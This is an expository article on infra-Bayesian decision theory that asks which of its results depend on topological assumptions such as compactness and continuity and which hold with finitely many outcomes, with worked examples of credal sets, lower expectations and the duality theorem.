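# Which infra-Bayesian results need topology, and which survive in finite settings

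## What infra-Bayesianism claims, and what it means for a result to need topology

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses do not include an exact description of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set it out in 2020 in a series of online posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory builds on imprecise probability, a field that represents a belief as a set of probability distributions. For each policy, an infra-Bayesian agent finds the lowest expected reward across the distributions in its set, and it follows the policy for which this minimum is highest.

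Kosoy and Appel formulated infra-Bayesianism using topology, the mathematics of nearness, limits and continuity. Their theorems concern compact spaces, weak convergence and continuous functionals. In a finite setting, such as an agent with two actions, two possible observations and ten time steps, some of the topological assumptions are unnecessary. Others still matter, and it is not obvious in advance which.

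### A coin that no hypothesis fits

Suppose an agent watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias is equally likely at the start. After n flips with k heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), tries this agent on several coins. If the coin fits the agent's assumptions, the forecast converges to the true bias. If the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation among the agent's hypotheses.

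The agent runs into trouble with a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on in runs of doubling length. After 31 flips, the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3, but the next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every run of heads, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, just before a run of tails twice as long. Its forecast keeps swinging between roughly 1/3 and 2/3, however much data it sees.

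This situation, in which the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, is called nonrealizability. When the true environment has positive prior probability, however small (a "grain of truth"), classical theorems guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions come to match what happens under the policy it follows. Without a grain of truth, the theorems no longer guarantee this. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a framework for handling nonrealizability in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results.

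There are two main reasons to expect nonrealizability outside toy cases. The first is that a learner cannot evaluate a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and the real world contains the learner along with much else. The second comes from games. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural and general class that avoids this is still an open problem, despite partial progress.

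In the comments under Gelb's post, a reader objected to the computational argument on the grounds that learning a hypothesis does not always require the power to simulate it. The reader imagined a learner that must decide which of two functions is labelling graphs. One returns the size of the largest set of mutually connected vertices, and the other returns the size of the largest set with no connections at all. Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a single graph on n vertices in which every pair is connected, since the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Someone replied in the same thread that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. That claim seems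 safe, though it is a judgement of plausibility and has not been proved. The infra-Bayesian theorems do not depend on it, because they hold whether nonrealizability is universal or merely common.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

An agent that cannot hope to learn the true environment may still be able to learn some property of it. Kosoy and Appel give the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over bit streams with this property. This hypothesis is true no matter how complex the process that generates the remaining bits. Kosoy and Pathak describe the same idea as a game. A hypothesis is a partial specification of the environment, an adversary may choose anything consistent with the specification, and the learner has to compete with a strategy that knows the specification but not the adversary's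 choices.

This differs from agnostic learning, the usual response to nonrealizability in learning theory. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy from a fixed list. According to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic guarantees in reinforcement learning are usually statistically infeasible, even with unlimited computing time.

Within the set, the agent has Knightian uncertainty, meaning it assigns no probabilities to the members. It therefore cannot average over them, and the infra-Bayesian rule is to judge each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the least favourable member "Murphy", but using the rule does not require believing that Murphy exists. The worst-case figure is a lower bound on expected reward, and an agent in a world that is not hostile will do better.

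Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. An agent called Omega chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask. The two answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of five cents, so he bets. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's, and it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected payoff is (1/4)(1.10) − (3/4)(1) = −$0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes in her set every distribution that makes the four combinations of true answers equally likely, with no restriction on how Omega's choice depends on them. For any bets she might plan, some distribution in the set gives her a negative expected payoff.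 Refusing gives zero under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

The whole problem has eight outcomes, four combinations of answers times two choices by Omega. Nothing in Ingrid's reasoning involves a limit.

### The basic objects

At each time step, an agent takes an action from a set A and receives an observation from a set O. These two sets are called alphabets. A history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, and a destiny is an infinite one. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses these terms. An environment maps a history and a new action to a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy gives an action for every history.

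Policies here are deterministic. A randomised policy assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence, and Kosoy and Appel do not want to make that assumption. An agent that wants to randomise can instead consult a random number generator as one of its actions. The generator is then part of the environment, and may be biased, insecure or missing.

A policy and an environment together determine a probability for every history. In Gelb's example, a bird can press one of three levers, which release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the bird's policy is to press lever 1 and, if no seeds come, to press lever 2. The history in which lever 1 fails and lever 2 works has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Multiplying in the same way at each further step gives the probabilities of longer histories, and the probabilities of all histories together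 determine a distribution over destinies.

Each step n brings a reward r_n between 0 and 1, which depends on the history so far. The agent's utility is the discounted sum

U = (1 − γ) Σ γ^n r_n,

where n runs over 0, 1, 2, … and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Gelb works with losses instead of rewards, which changes only the sign of the problem. Since the powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ), the factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1. It also gives a bound that does a great deal of work later on. Everything from step N onwards contributes at most γ^N to the utility. With γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first fifty steps together are worth about 0.005.

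A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Isaac Levi introduced the term in his work on rational belief, and Peter Walley later built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. If it contains p and q, it also contains every distribution you can get by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them. Adding mixtures never changes the worst-case expected value, because a mixture's expected value lies between those of its parts. Closed means that the set contains its limits, a condition explained below.

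The lower expectation of a function f over a set of distributions is the infimum of f's expected values under those distributions. The infimum is the largest number that none of those values falls below. It equals the smallest value if there is one, and whether there is one is one of the places where topology enters.

An interactive problem needs more than a single credal set, because different policies lead to different destinies. The hypothesis is therefore a belief function, which maps each policy to a credal set over destinies.

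The full theory replaces distributions with slightly richer objects called a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a nonnegative measure, like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a nonnegative constant. It gives a function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum or integral of f weighted by m. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) writes m as λμ, a probability distribution μ scaled by a number λ. An ordinary distribution is the case λ = 1, b = 0. The other cases arise when an agent updates on what it learns and has to keep track of the possibilities it has ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures in a canonical form, normalised so that the constant functions 0 and 1 have lower expectations 0 and 1 respectively.

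Much of the theory does not need a-measures. Gelb's sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, works with credal sets until its fifth and last part. Kosoy and Appel's introduction now directs newcomers to that sequence and describes its own notation as obsolete.

### Three outcomes and two distributions

The running example has three possible outcomes, x1, x2 and y, and two distributions over them. It does not come from a published source.

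| | x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| q | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The agent has Knightian uncertainty between p and q. Its credal set consists of p, q and all their mixtures. If each distribution is plotted as a point with its three probabilities as coordinates, the credal set is the line segment from p to q.

A bet that pays 1 on x1 has expected value 0.6 under p and 0.1 under q, so its lower expectation is 0.1. The agent would choose a certain 0.15 over this bet. A Bayesian who gave p and q equal weight would value the bet at 0.35 and take it.

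Lower expectations do not add up as ordinary expectations do. The bet on x1 is worth 0.1 and a bet on x2 is worth 0.2, but a single bet that pays on either is worth 0.4, since its expected value is 0.8 under p and 0.4 under q. This is more than the 0.3 from adding the separate values because the two bets hedge each other. The worst case for x1 is q and the worst case for x2 is p, and they cannot both hold.

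Finding any lower expectation here takes two weighted sums and a comparison. More generally, Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that linear programming computes lower expectations efficiently when the set of outcomes is finite.

### When two destinies are close

With infinite sequences, the arithmetic no longer finishes in finitely many steps, so arguments have to use closeness instead. Two destinies are close if they agree for a long time. If they first differ at step t, the distance between them is γ^t. Under this distance, a sequence of destinies converges to a destiny h if, for every N, all but finitely many members of the sequence agree with h on the first N steps.

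A function on destinies is continuous if, whenever a sequence of destinies converges, the values of the function converge to its value at the limit. Discounted utility is continuous because destinies that share their first N steps differ in utility by at most γ^N, which goes to zero as N grows. Many natural functions are not continuous. One example is the function that equals 1 if a red light ever comes on and 0 otherwise. Let h_k be the destiny in which the light comes on at step k and at no other time. These destinies converge to the one in which the light never comes on, but the function equals 1 at every h_k and 0 at the limit. The utility function for a goal of the form "make this happen eventually" is discontinuous for the same reason. Long-run average reward is also discontinuous, since it does not depend on any finite stretch of the sequence.

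A metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, is compact. Removing the endpoints makes it non-compact, because every subsequence of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which is no longer in the space. The whole numbers are not compact either, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

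With finite alphabets, the space of destinies is compact, which follows from applying the pigeonhole principle repeatedly. In any infinite sequence of destinies, infinitely many share a first step, because only finitely many first steps are possible. Among those, infinitely many also share a second step, and so on. Picking one destiny with the shared first step, then a later one with the shared first two steps, and continuing this way gives a convergent subsequence. The argument fails if the first observation can be any whole number. A sequence whose k-th destiny begins with observation k has no convergent subsequence, because any two of its destinies differ at the first observation.

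A continuous function on a compact space reaches a highest and a lowest value. If either condition fails, the function may only approach them, as 1 − 1/n approaches 1 over the positive whole numbers but never reaches it. Proofs throughout infra-Bayesian theory use compactness and continuity to show that a best element exists, including the 2020 proof that optimal policies exist.

A set is clopen if it is both open and closed, or equivalently, if its indicator function, equal to 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere, is continuous. The set of destinies that begin with a particular history is clopen, since any destiny close enough to a member begins with that history too.

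### When two distributions are close

Beliefs are sets of distributions over destinies, so distributions need a notion of nearness as well. Two candidates are in common use.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Weak convergence is less demanding than convergence in this distance. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to P if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its expected value under P. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), a study of how credal sets behave under repeated updating, also uses this standard definition. For destinies over finite alphabets, weak convergence means that the probability of each finite history converges to its probability under P.

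Suppose a coin is fair for the first k flips and lands heads every time after that. For large k, an agent that discounts the future has almost no reason to distinguish it from a coin that is always fair, because the two give identical probabilities to everything in the first k flips and the expected utilities differ by at most γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. As k grows, the first coin's distribution converges weakly to the second's. Yet their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, for every k, because the event "from some point on, every flip is heads" has probability 1 under the first coin and 0 under the second. This event contributes fully to the distance even though no observer could ever confirm it.

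The mismatch is worse for a learner that aims to be approximately right. Suppose one coin has bias 0.5 and another has bias 0.501. Over a hundred independent flips, the total variation distance between them is only about 0.008. Over infinitely many it is 1, because the long-run frequency of heads separates the two with certainty. By this measure, a hypothesis that is slightly off about a repeated event is as bad as one that is wrong about everything. Under nonrealizability every precise hypothesis is slightly off about something, so a measure of closeness that requires exact agreement is of little use.

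Weak convergence also preserves compactness, in that the distributions over a compact space themselves form a compact space. Every credal set over such a space, being closed, is therefore compact too. This fails under total variation if there are infinitely many destinies. Distributions that each put all their probability on a different destiny are at distance 1 from one another, so no sequence of distinct ones has a convergent subsequence.

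Weak convergence, however, guarantees that expected values converge only for continuous functions. In the red light example, the distributions that put probability 1 on h_k converge weakly, as k grows, to certainty that the light never comes on. The probability that it comes on at some time is 1 for every k but 0 in the limit. Anyone who uses weak convergence therefore has to restrict the utilities and events the theory can handle, or prove separately that a given discontinuous one causes no problem.

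Over a finite set of outcomes the choice disappears. There both notions mean that each outcome's probability converges.

### Four settings and three verdicts

How much of this machinery a result needs depends on where one asks the question. Four settings cover the ground.

| Setting | Example | Compact? | Does "the first observation was exactly o" have a continuous indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, finite alphabets | ten coin flips | yes | yes |
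| Infinite horizon, finite alphabets | endless coin flips | yes | yes |
| Compact continuous spaces | a dial that reads anything from 0 to 1 | yes | no |
| Non-compact spaces | a counter that shows any whole number | no | yes for whole numbers |

With a finite horizon and finite alphabets, there are finitely many histories and finitely many deterministic policies, though the number of policies can be very large. With two actions, two observations and three steps, the agent has seven situations in which to choose an action, so there are 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies. With ten steps there are 2^1023. In both cases a best deterministic policy exists, because any finite list of numbers has a largest entry.

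The main setting of Gelb's sequence is an infinite horizon with finite alphabets. There are uncountably many destinies, but discounting lets a finite horizon approximate each of them as closely as one likes.

Continuous spaces bring a different difficulty because the indicator of a sharp event can be discontinuous even though the space is still compact. Suppose a dial can show any number from 0 to 1. The readings 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001, … converge to 0.5, but the indicator of "the dial shows more than 0.5" is 1 at every reading in the sequence and 0 at the limit. The robust bandits of Kosoy and Pathak also use continuous spaces, with a learner repeatedly picking a point in one ball and observing a point in another.

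For the counter, by contrast, sharp events about whole numbers are continuous because distinct whole numbers are never close, but the space is not compact. Continuity and compactness are independent assumptions, and a proof may need one without the other.

In a given setting, a result may fail without the topological assumption, survive in a weaker form, or survive whole with an elementary proof. One example is the claim that for every credal set and every bounded continuous payoff, some member of the set is worst. In the running example, the proof is elementary because the expected value changes linearly along the segment from p to q, so one of the endpoints is worst. The claim also holds for endless coin flips and for dials, but the proof uses compactness. For whole numbers it is false. Let the credal set contain all distributions over 1, 2, 3, … and let the payoff be 1/n when the counter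 shows n. Every distribution gives a positive expected payoff, and some give one arbitrarily close to 0, so the lower expectation is 0 and no member attains it. It is still true that some member comes within any chosen margin of the lower expectation, and this weaker claim is enough for many practical purposes.

Showing that a result needs topology requires a counterexample, because a proof that uses compactness shows only that compactness is sufficient. A different proof might not need it.

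Some topological questions remain even in a finite setting. Finitely many outcomes still have infinitely many distributions over them, and a set of those distributions can lack part of its boundary. For example, deleting the endpoint q from the segment between p and q leaves a set of distributions over the same three outcomes that is still convex but no longer closed. The lower expectation of the bet on x1 is still 0.1, because mixtures with enough weight on q have expected values arbitrarily close to 0.1, though none equals it. An agent that buys the bet for 0.1 now has a strictly positive expected profit under every distribution it considers possible, but these expected profits have no positive lower bound. The segments with and without q are different sets, but they give every bet the same lower expectation.

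## Describing a belief as a set or as a functional

The segment from p to q gives every bet the same lower expectation whether or not it includes the endpoint q, so someone who knows only how the agent values each bet cannot tell which of the two sets it has. This raises the questions of how much of a set can be recovered from its lower expectations, and which lists of valuations come from a set.

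A functional is a rule that takes a whole function and returns a number. Here the function is a payoff f and the number is its lower expectation. If H is the set of a-measures that makes up a belief, the corresponding functional is

h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

### The duality theorem

Getting h from H takes only this formula. Getting H back from h takes a theorem, which Appel posted in *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an online forum's index of posts on the subject, dates it to 27 August 2020. The setting is a compact metric space X, with continuous payoffs between 0 and 1. Theorem 4 of the post goes from sets to functionals, and Theorem 5 goes back. Together they match infradistributions one to one with the functionals that have four properties:

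- Concavity: h(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ t h(f) + (1 − t) h(g) for every t between 0 and 1.
- Monotonicity: if f pays at least as much as g in every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
- Normalisation: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
- Lipschitz continuity: for some constant L, changing a payoff by at most ε in every outcome changes its value by at most Lε.

A second version of the theorem requires only uniform continuity instead of the Lipschitz property, and relaxes the condition on the set to match.

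Concavity expresses the value of hedging, as with the bets on x1 and x2 in the running example.

The set corresponding to h contains every pair (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all payoffs f. Equivalently, b must be at least the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all f. Apart from some minus signs, this supremum is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of h, a standard tool of convex analysis, and Kosoy and Appel call the theorem LF-duality after it.

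### What each condition on the set does

Many different sets can have the same lower expectations. The canonical form is the largest of them. Three of its conditions (convexity, closure and upper completion) ensure that nothing can be added to it without changing h.

Adding mixtures to a set of a-measures leaves h unchanged, as it does for distributions. Taking the closure also leaves h(f) unchanged when f is continuous. If members (m_k, b_k) of the set converge to (m, b), with the measures converging weakly, then m_k(f) + b_k converges to m(f) + b. Each m_k(f) + b_k is at least h(f), so the limit is too. This can fail when f is discontinuous. For example, let f be 1 if the red light ever comes on and 0 otherwise, and consider the distributions that each assign probability 1 to the light coming on at a particular step. The lower expectation of f over this set is 1. The closure adds a distribution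 that assigns probability 1 to the light never coming on, which lowers the lower expectation to 0.

Upper completion adds pairs whose value is never lower than that of a pair already in the set. The simplest way to make one is to raise b. One can also replace weight with a constant. For example, removing the weight of 0.2 on y from p and adding 0.2 to b gives f the value 0.6f(x1) + 0.2f(x2) + 0.2, which is never below the expected value under p because payoffs are capped at 1. In general, one can add to a pair in the set any pair whose own value is nonnegative for every payoff between 0 and 1. The added pair may have negative weights if its constant is large enough to offset them, so the canonical set contains some signed measures that never affect the worst-case value.

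A point in the set is minimal if subtracting any such pair from it gives a point outside the set. In the running example, the minimal points are the distributions on the segment from p to q, each with b = 0. Lower expectations depend only on the minimal points, and the other points are included to make the description unique. The theorem requires minimal points to have no negative weights, which makes h monotone, and to have bounded total weight, which makes h Lipschitz. If no minimal point has total weight above L, then raising every payoff by ε raises the value under each minimal point by at most Lε.

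Two small examples, neither from a published source, show that the continuity conditions matter even with a single outcome. A payoff is then one number x between 0 and 1, and an a-measure is a straight line λx + b with λ and b nonnegative. The first example is h(x) = √x. This functional is concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without limit near 0. The relevant a-measures are the tangents to the curve, and their slopes λ have no upper bound. For example, the tangent is x + 1/4 at x = 1/4 and 5x + 1/20 at x = 1/100.

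Now let h be 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. It is still concave, monotone and normalised. But any line that stays on or above h has b of at least 1, so every set of such lines gives the payoff 0 a value of at least 1 instead of 0. Therefore, no set of a-measures yields this h. With finitely many outcomes, concavity forces h to be continuous at payoffs strictly between 0 and 1, but one still has to assume continuity at the edges.

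You can also tell from the functional what kind of belief it describes. The relevant properties are easiest to state when payoffs can be any size, which Kosoy and Appel allowed from December 2020. If every minimal point has b = 0, multiplying a payoff by a ≥ 0 multiplies its value by a, so h(af) = a h(f). If every minimal point has total weight 1, adding a constant c to a payoff adds c to its value. When both conditions hold, the belief is an ordinary credal set, and Kosoy and Appel call it crisp.

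### The theorem with three outcomes

For the running example, the functional is the smaller of two linear functions:

h(f) = min( 0.6f(x1) + 0.2f(x2) + 0.2f(y), 0.1f(x1) + 0.3f(x2) + 0.6f(y) ).

Suppose someone knows h but not the distributions behind it. From bets for and against single outcomes, they can learn that the probability of x1 lies between 0.1 and 0.6, that of x2 between 0.2 and 0.3, and that of y between 0.2 and 0.6. These bounds do not determine the credal set, because the distribution r = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) satisfies all of them but does not lie on the segment from p to q.

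A bet that mixes outcomes shows that r is not in the credal set. Let g pay 0.8 on x1, nothing on x2 and 1 on y. Its expected value is 0.68 under both p and q, so its lower expectation h(g) is 0.68. Its expected value under r is only 0.60, so if r were in the credal set, h(g) could be at most 0.60.

One way to find such a bet is to take the point c of the segment nearest to r, which is about (0.529, 0.214, 0.257), and use the difference c − r as the payoff. This difference is proportional to (1, −3, 2), and shifting and scaling it to fit between 0 and 1 gives (0.8, 0, 1), which is g. The same method works for any closed convex set C of distributions over finitely many outcomes and any distribution r outside it, with c as the point of C nearest to r and c − r as the payoff. No member s of C can have a lower expected payoff than c, because a small step from c towards s would then lead closer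 to r. The expected payoff under c exceeds that under r by the squared distance between them. So for each distribution outside C, some bet has a lower expected payoff under that distribution than under any member of C, which means that the lower expectations determine C.

Uniqueness in the finite case requires only this separation of a point from a convex set in ordinary space. The same geometry determines how large the constant b must be. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest value of h(f) − r(f) is 0.08, attained at the bet g. The canonical set therefore contains the pair (r, b) exactly when b is at least 0.08.

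The other half of the theorem constructs a set from a functional. If there are finitely many outcomes and h is concave, then through each point of its graph away from the edges there is a plane that lies on or above the whole graph. The plane has the form m(f) + b. The weights in m are nonnegative because h is monotone. If an outcome had a negative weight, raising its payoff from the point where the plane touches the graph would put the plane below the graph. The constant b is nonnegative because it is the plane's value at f = 0, which is at least h(0) = 0. So each plane is an a-measure, and the lower expectation over all of them equals h away from the edges. Continuity extends the result to the edges.

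### Starting from prices

In practice, someone might start by stating a belief as a few prices rather than as a set or a full functional. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) works through an example of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. This means the agent will pay up to 0.28 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and will sell that bet for 0.7 or more.

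There are two ways to value a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The first is to minimise its expected value over the set. The expected value is 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28 at the lowest probability of heads and 2.70 at the highest, so the lower expectation is 2.28. The second uses only the prices. The gamble is a sure 2 plus one bet on heads, which is worth at least 0.28, so the gamble is worth at least 2.28. Similarly, a gamble that pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails is a sure 3 minus 2.5 bets on heads. At the agent's selling price of 0.7 per bet, its value is 3 − 1.75 = 1.25, which is also the minimum over the set. With finitely many outcomes and prices, the two methods agree by the duality theorem of linear programming.

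Some betting prices do not correspond to any credal set. Suppose an agent would pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 on heads and 0.5 for a bet that returns 1 on tails. It would then spend 1.1 on a pair of bets that always returns 1. These prices require the probability of heads to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. Troffaes explains that the set of probabilities compatible with an agent's prices is empty exactly when the prices commit the agent to a sure loss.

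### Infinitely many outcomes in a compact space

With infinitely many outcomes, the nearest-point construction is not available in general, so the proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem instead. This theorem separates points from closed convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces, but the separator it gives is an abstract continuous linear functional. The proof needs the separator between a measure and a set of measures to be a payoff, and the plane above the graph of h to be a measure. Both are true for a compact space, because the continuous linear functionals on the continuous payoffs are exactly the finite signed measures and, under weak convergence, the continuous linear functionals on the measures are exactly the continuous payoffs. The general proof relies mainly on this duality between measures and continuous functions.

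Kosoy and Appel also use Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to show that every member of the canonical set has a minimal point below it. The following argument, which is not from their posts, avoids the lemma. By compactness, among the members below a given one, there is one with the smallest value of m(1) + 2b, where m(1) is the total weight. Subtracting any further permitted pair would lower that value, so this member is minimal. From December 2020 they avoided the issue by allowing payoffs of any size. Upper completion then only raises b, and one finds a minimal point by lowering b as far as possible while keeping the pair in the set.

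Compactness itself is harder to do without.

### A functional with no set behind it

Suppose that a counter can show any whole number, and value a payoff f by

h(f) = liminf f(n),

the limit, as N grows, of the infimum of f over all numbers above N. If f(n) settles down to a limit, h(f) is that limit. If f alternates between 0 and 1, h(f) is 0.

This h is monotone and gives each constant payoff its own value. It is concave, because the eventual floor of a mixture of payoffs is at least the same mixture of their eventual floors. It is Lipschitz with constant 1, because changing f by at most ε everywhere changes h(f) by at most ε. On a compact space, these properties would guarantee a set of a-measures with h as its lower expectation, but no such set exists here.

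To see why, let f_n be 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 on the numbers above n. Each f_n is eventually 1, so h(f_n) = 1 for every n. Suppose some set of a-measures had h as its lower expectation, and let (m, b) be any member. Then m(f_n) + b ≥ 1 for every n. But m(f_n) is the weight m places on numbers above n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows because m has finite total weight. Hence b ≥ 1. Since this holds for every member, the set's lower expectation of the constant payoff 0 is at least 1. But h(0) = 0, so no such set exists.

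An agent with this functional would pay 1 for a bet that the counter shows more than n, for any number n. It is certain of each of these events, but no number satisfies all of them. An ordinary measure cannot represent these beliefs, because it must put all its weight on actual numbers.

Compactness prevents the problem through Dini's theorem. If a sequence of continuous functions on a compact space decreases pointwise to a continuous limit, it converges uniformly. The values of a Lipschitz functional on the sequence then converge to its value at the limit. On the whole numbers, the f_n decrease to 0 at every point, but the largest gap between f_n and 0 is 1 for every n.

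### How Appel repaired the theorem

In December 2020 Kosoy and Appel extended the theory to Polish spaces, which include the whole numbers and the real line. Appel later found that the proof of duality for these spaces was wrong, and used the liminf example to explain the mistake and its repair in a LessWrong post dated 22 April 2022.

Appel described the proof as "kinda sloppy" about the topology on the space of payoffs. The 2020 version used the topology of uniform convergence, in which the distance between two payoffs is their largest difference. The Hahn–Banach theorem requires certain sets to be open, closed or compact, and Appel had checked these conditions in the wrong topology. On a non-compact space, some linear functionals that are continuous under uniform convergence do not come from any ordinary measure. One can still find a plane above the graph of h, but it may not be an a-measure.

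The 2020 definition already excluded the liminf counterexample, because it included a condition that liminf violates, compact almost-support. This condition requires that, for every ε, there is a compact set of outcomes such that changing a payoff only outside that set changes the payoff's value by at most ε times the size of the change. Appel had to repair the proof and the understanding of why such a condition belongs in the definition.

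The repair uses the strict topology. Payoffs f_k converge strictly to f if they converge uniformly on every compact subset and the f_k are all bounded by the same constant. The compact subsets of the whole numbers are the finite ones, so the f_n above converge strictly to 0, while liminf is 1 on every f_n and 0 on their limit.

Appel motivates the choice by asking that μ_k(f_k) converge to μ(f) when the distributions μ_k converge weakly to μ and the payoffs f_k change along with them. Strict convergence of f_k to f is exactly what guarantees this. Without a common bound on the payoffs, it can fail. For instance, let μ_k put probability 1/k on the number k and the rest on 1, and let f_k pay k on the number k and nothing elsewhere. The distributions converge to the one that puts all its probability on 1, and the payoffs converge to 0 on every finite set, but the expected payoff is 1 for every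 k above 1.

The repaired theorem concerns functionals that are concave, monotone, Lipschitz with constant 1 and nonnegative at 0. Such a functional is a lower expectation over a set of a-measures if and only if it is continuous along descending families of payoffs. On the whole numbers, this means that if payoffs decrease to a limit at every number, the functional's values on those payoffs decrease to its value on the limit. Appel named this "Antiscott" continuity because it mirrors Scott continuity, which computer scientists use for functions built up from below.

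Continuity along ascending families is a separate condition, which concerns the size of the set. According to Appel, it holds when the set is small, in the sense that the minimal points with b below any given bound have a compact closure. The set of all distributions over the whole numbers is too large. Its functional h(f) is the infimum of f over all whole numbers, the valuation of an agent that knows nothing about the counter. This functional is continuous along descending families but not along ascending ones. Payoffs that pay 1 up to n and nothing afterwards increase to the constant 1 as n grows, but h assigns 0 to each of them and 1 to the constant.

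A functional with both kinds of continuity is continuous in the strict topology, and Appel made strict continuity part of the definition of an inframeasure, which is an infradistribution without normalisation. Strict continuity is equivalent to a slightly weakened form of the compact almost-support condition, so what looked like a technical patch in 2020 now follows from requiring h to be continuous. However, the definition excludes complete ignorance about a whole number, which is one of the simplest beliefs someone might want to express. Appel left the 115 pages of proofs out of the post and offered them on request, but the liminf counterexample doesn't depend on them.

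### Giving up countable additivity

The other way to accommodate liminf is to also allow probabilities that are only finitely additive. Ordinary probability is countably additive, which means that the probabilities of any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. A finitely additive probability has to obey this rule only for finitely many events at a time. It can therefore give every whole number probability 0 and the set of all whole numbers probability 1.

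Let H be the set of all finitely additive probabilities on the whole numbers that give every finite set probability 0. Under any of them, f_n has expected value 1 for every n, and the earlier contradiction disappears because the tail's probability no longer has to shrink. Changing a payoff on finitely many numbers does not affect its expected value, so under each member of H the expected value of f is at least the infimum of f above N, for every N, and therefore at least liminf f(n). Some member gives probability 1 to an infinite set along which f approaches its liminf, and under that member the expected value of f equals liminf f(n). The lower expectation of f over H is therefore exactly liminf f(n).

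Much of the older literature on imprecise probability works this way. Troffaes, following Walley, models a belief as a closed convex set of finitely additive probabilities. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler also used finitely additive probabilities when they derived the worst-case decision rule from axioms about preferences. Troffaes compares this rule with several others. With this approach, the payoffs only need to be bounded, and the outcomes need no topology. Worst cases also exist again. For the counter that pays 1/n, every member of H attains the lower expectation of 0, which no countably additive distribution can do.

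The approach has two drawbacks. Nobody can write down a member of H explicitly, since proving that one exists takes some form of the axiom of choice. Averaging in stages can also give different results depending on the order, which is awkward for an agent whose observations arrive one at a time. Suppose an agent gives each of two independent counters a distribution from H. Given the value of either counter, the other is certain to show a higher number. The probability that the second counter is ahead is therefore 1 or 0, depending on which counter the agent averages over first.

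In December 2020, Kosoy and Appel considered using finitely additive measures to handle discontinuous payoffs. They thought this could probably work if someone needed it, but they expected subtle difficulties throughout and would have had to recheck every proof. They kept countable additivity. With finitely many outcomes, finitely additive and countably additive probabilities are the same.

### What the theory uses the duality for

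An agent that starts with a set of distributions can act without the duality theorem by computing a lower expectation for each policy and comparing the results. Its expected reward is at least the worst-case value by the definition of an infimum, in any space and with either kind of probability.

The theorem matters when someone defines a belief, or an operation on beliefs, through the functional. For example, Kosoy and Appel write their update rule as a formula in h, and they combine a belief about x with conditional beliefs about y by evaluating one functional inside another. It is usually easy to check that the result is concave and monotone. Duality then gives a set of a-measures whose worst-case value is the result, so the new belief can still be read as a range of possible environments. For liminf on the whole numbers, this reading requires accepting probabilities that are only finitely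 additive.

The canonical form helps decide whether two descriptions give the same belief, but a program does not have to store it, since with finitely many outcomes the extreme points are often enough. The 2020 error concerned non-compact spaces, so the original theorem still covers destinies over finite alphabets, which form a compact space even when the horizon is infinite.

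## Whether an optimal policy exists

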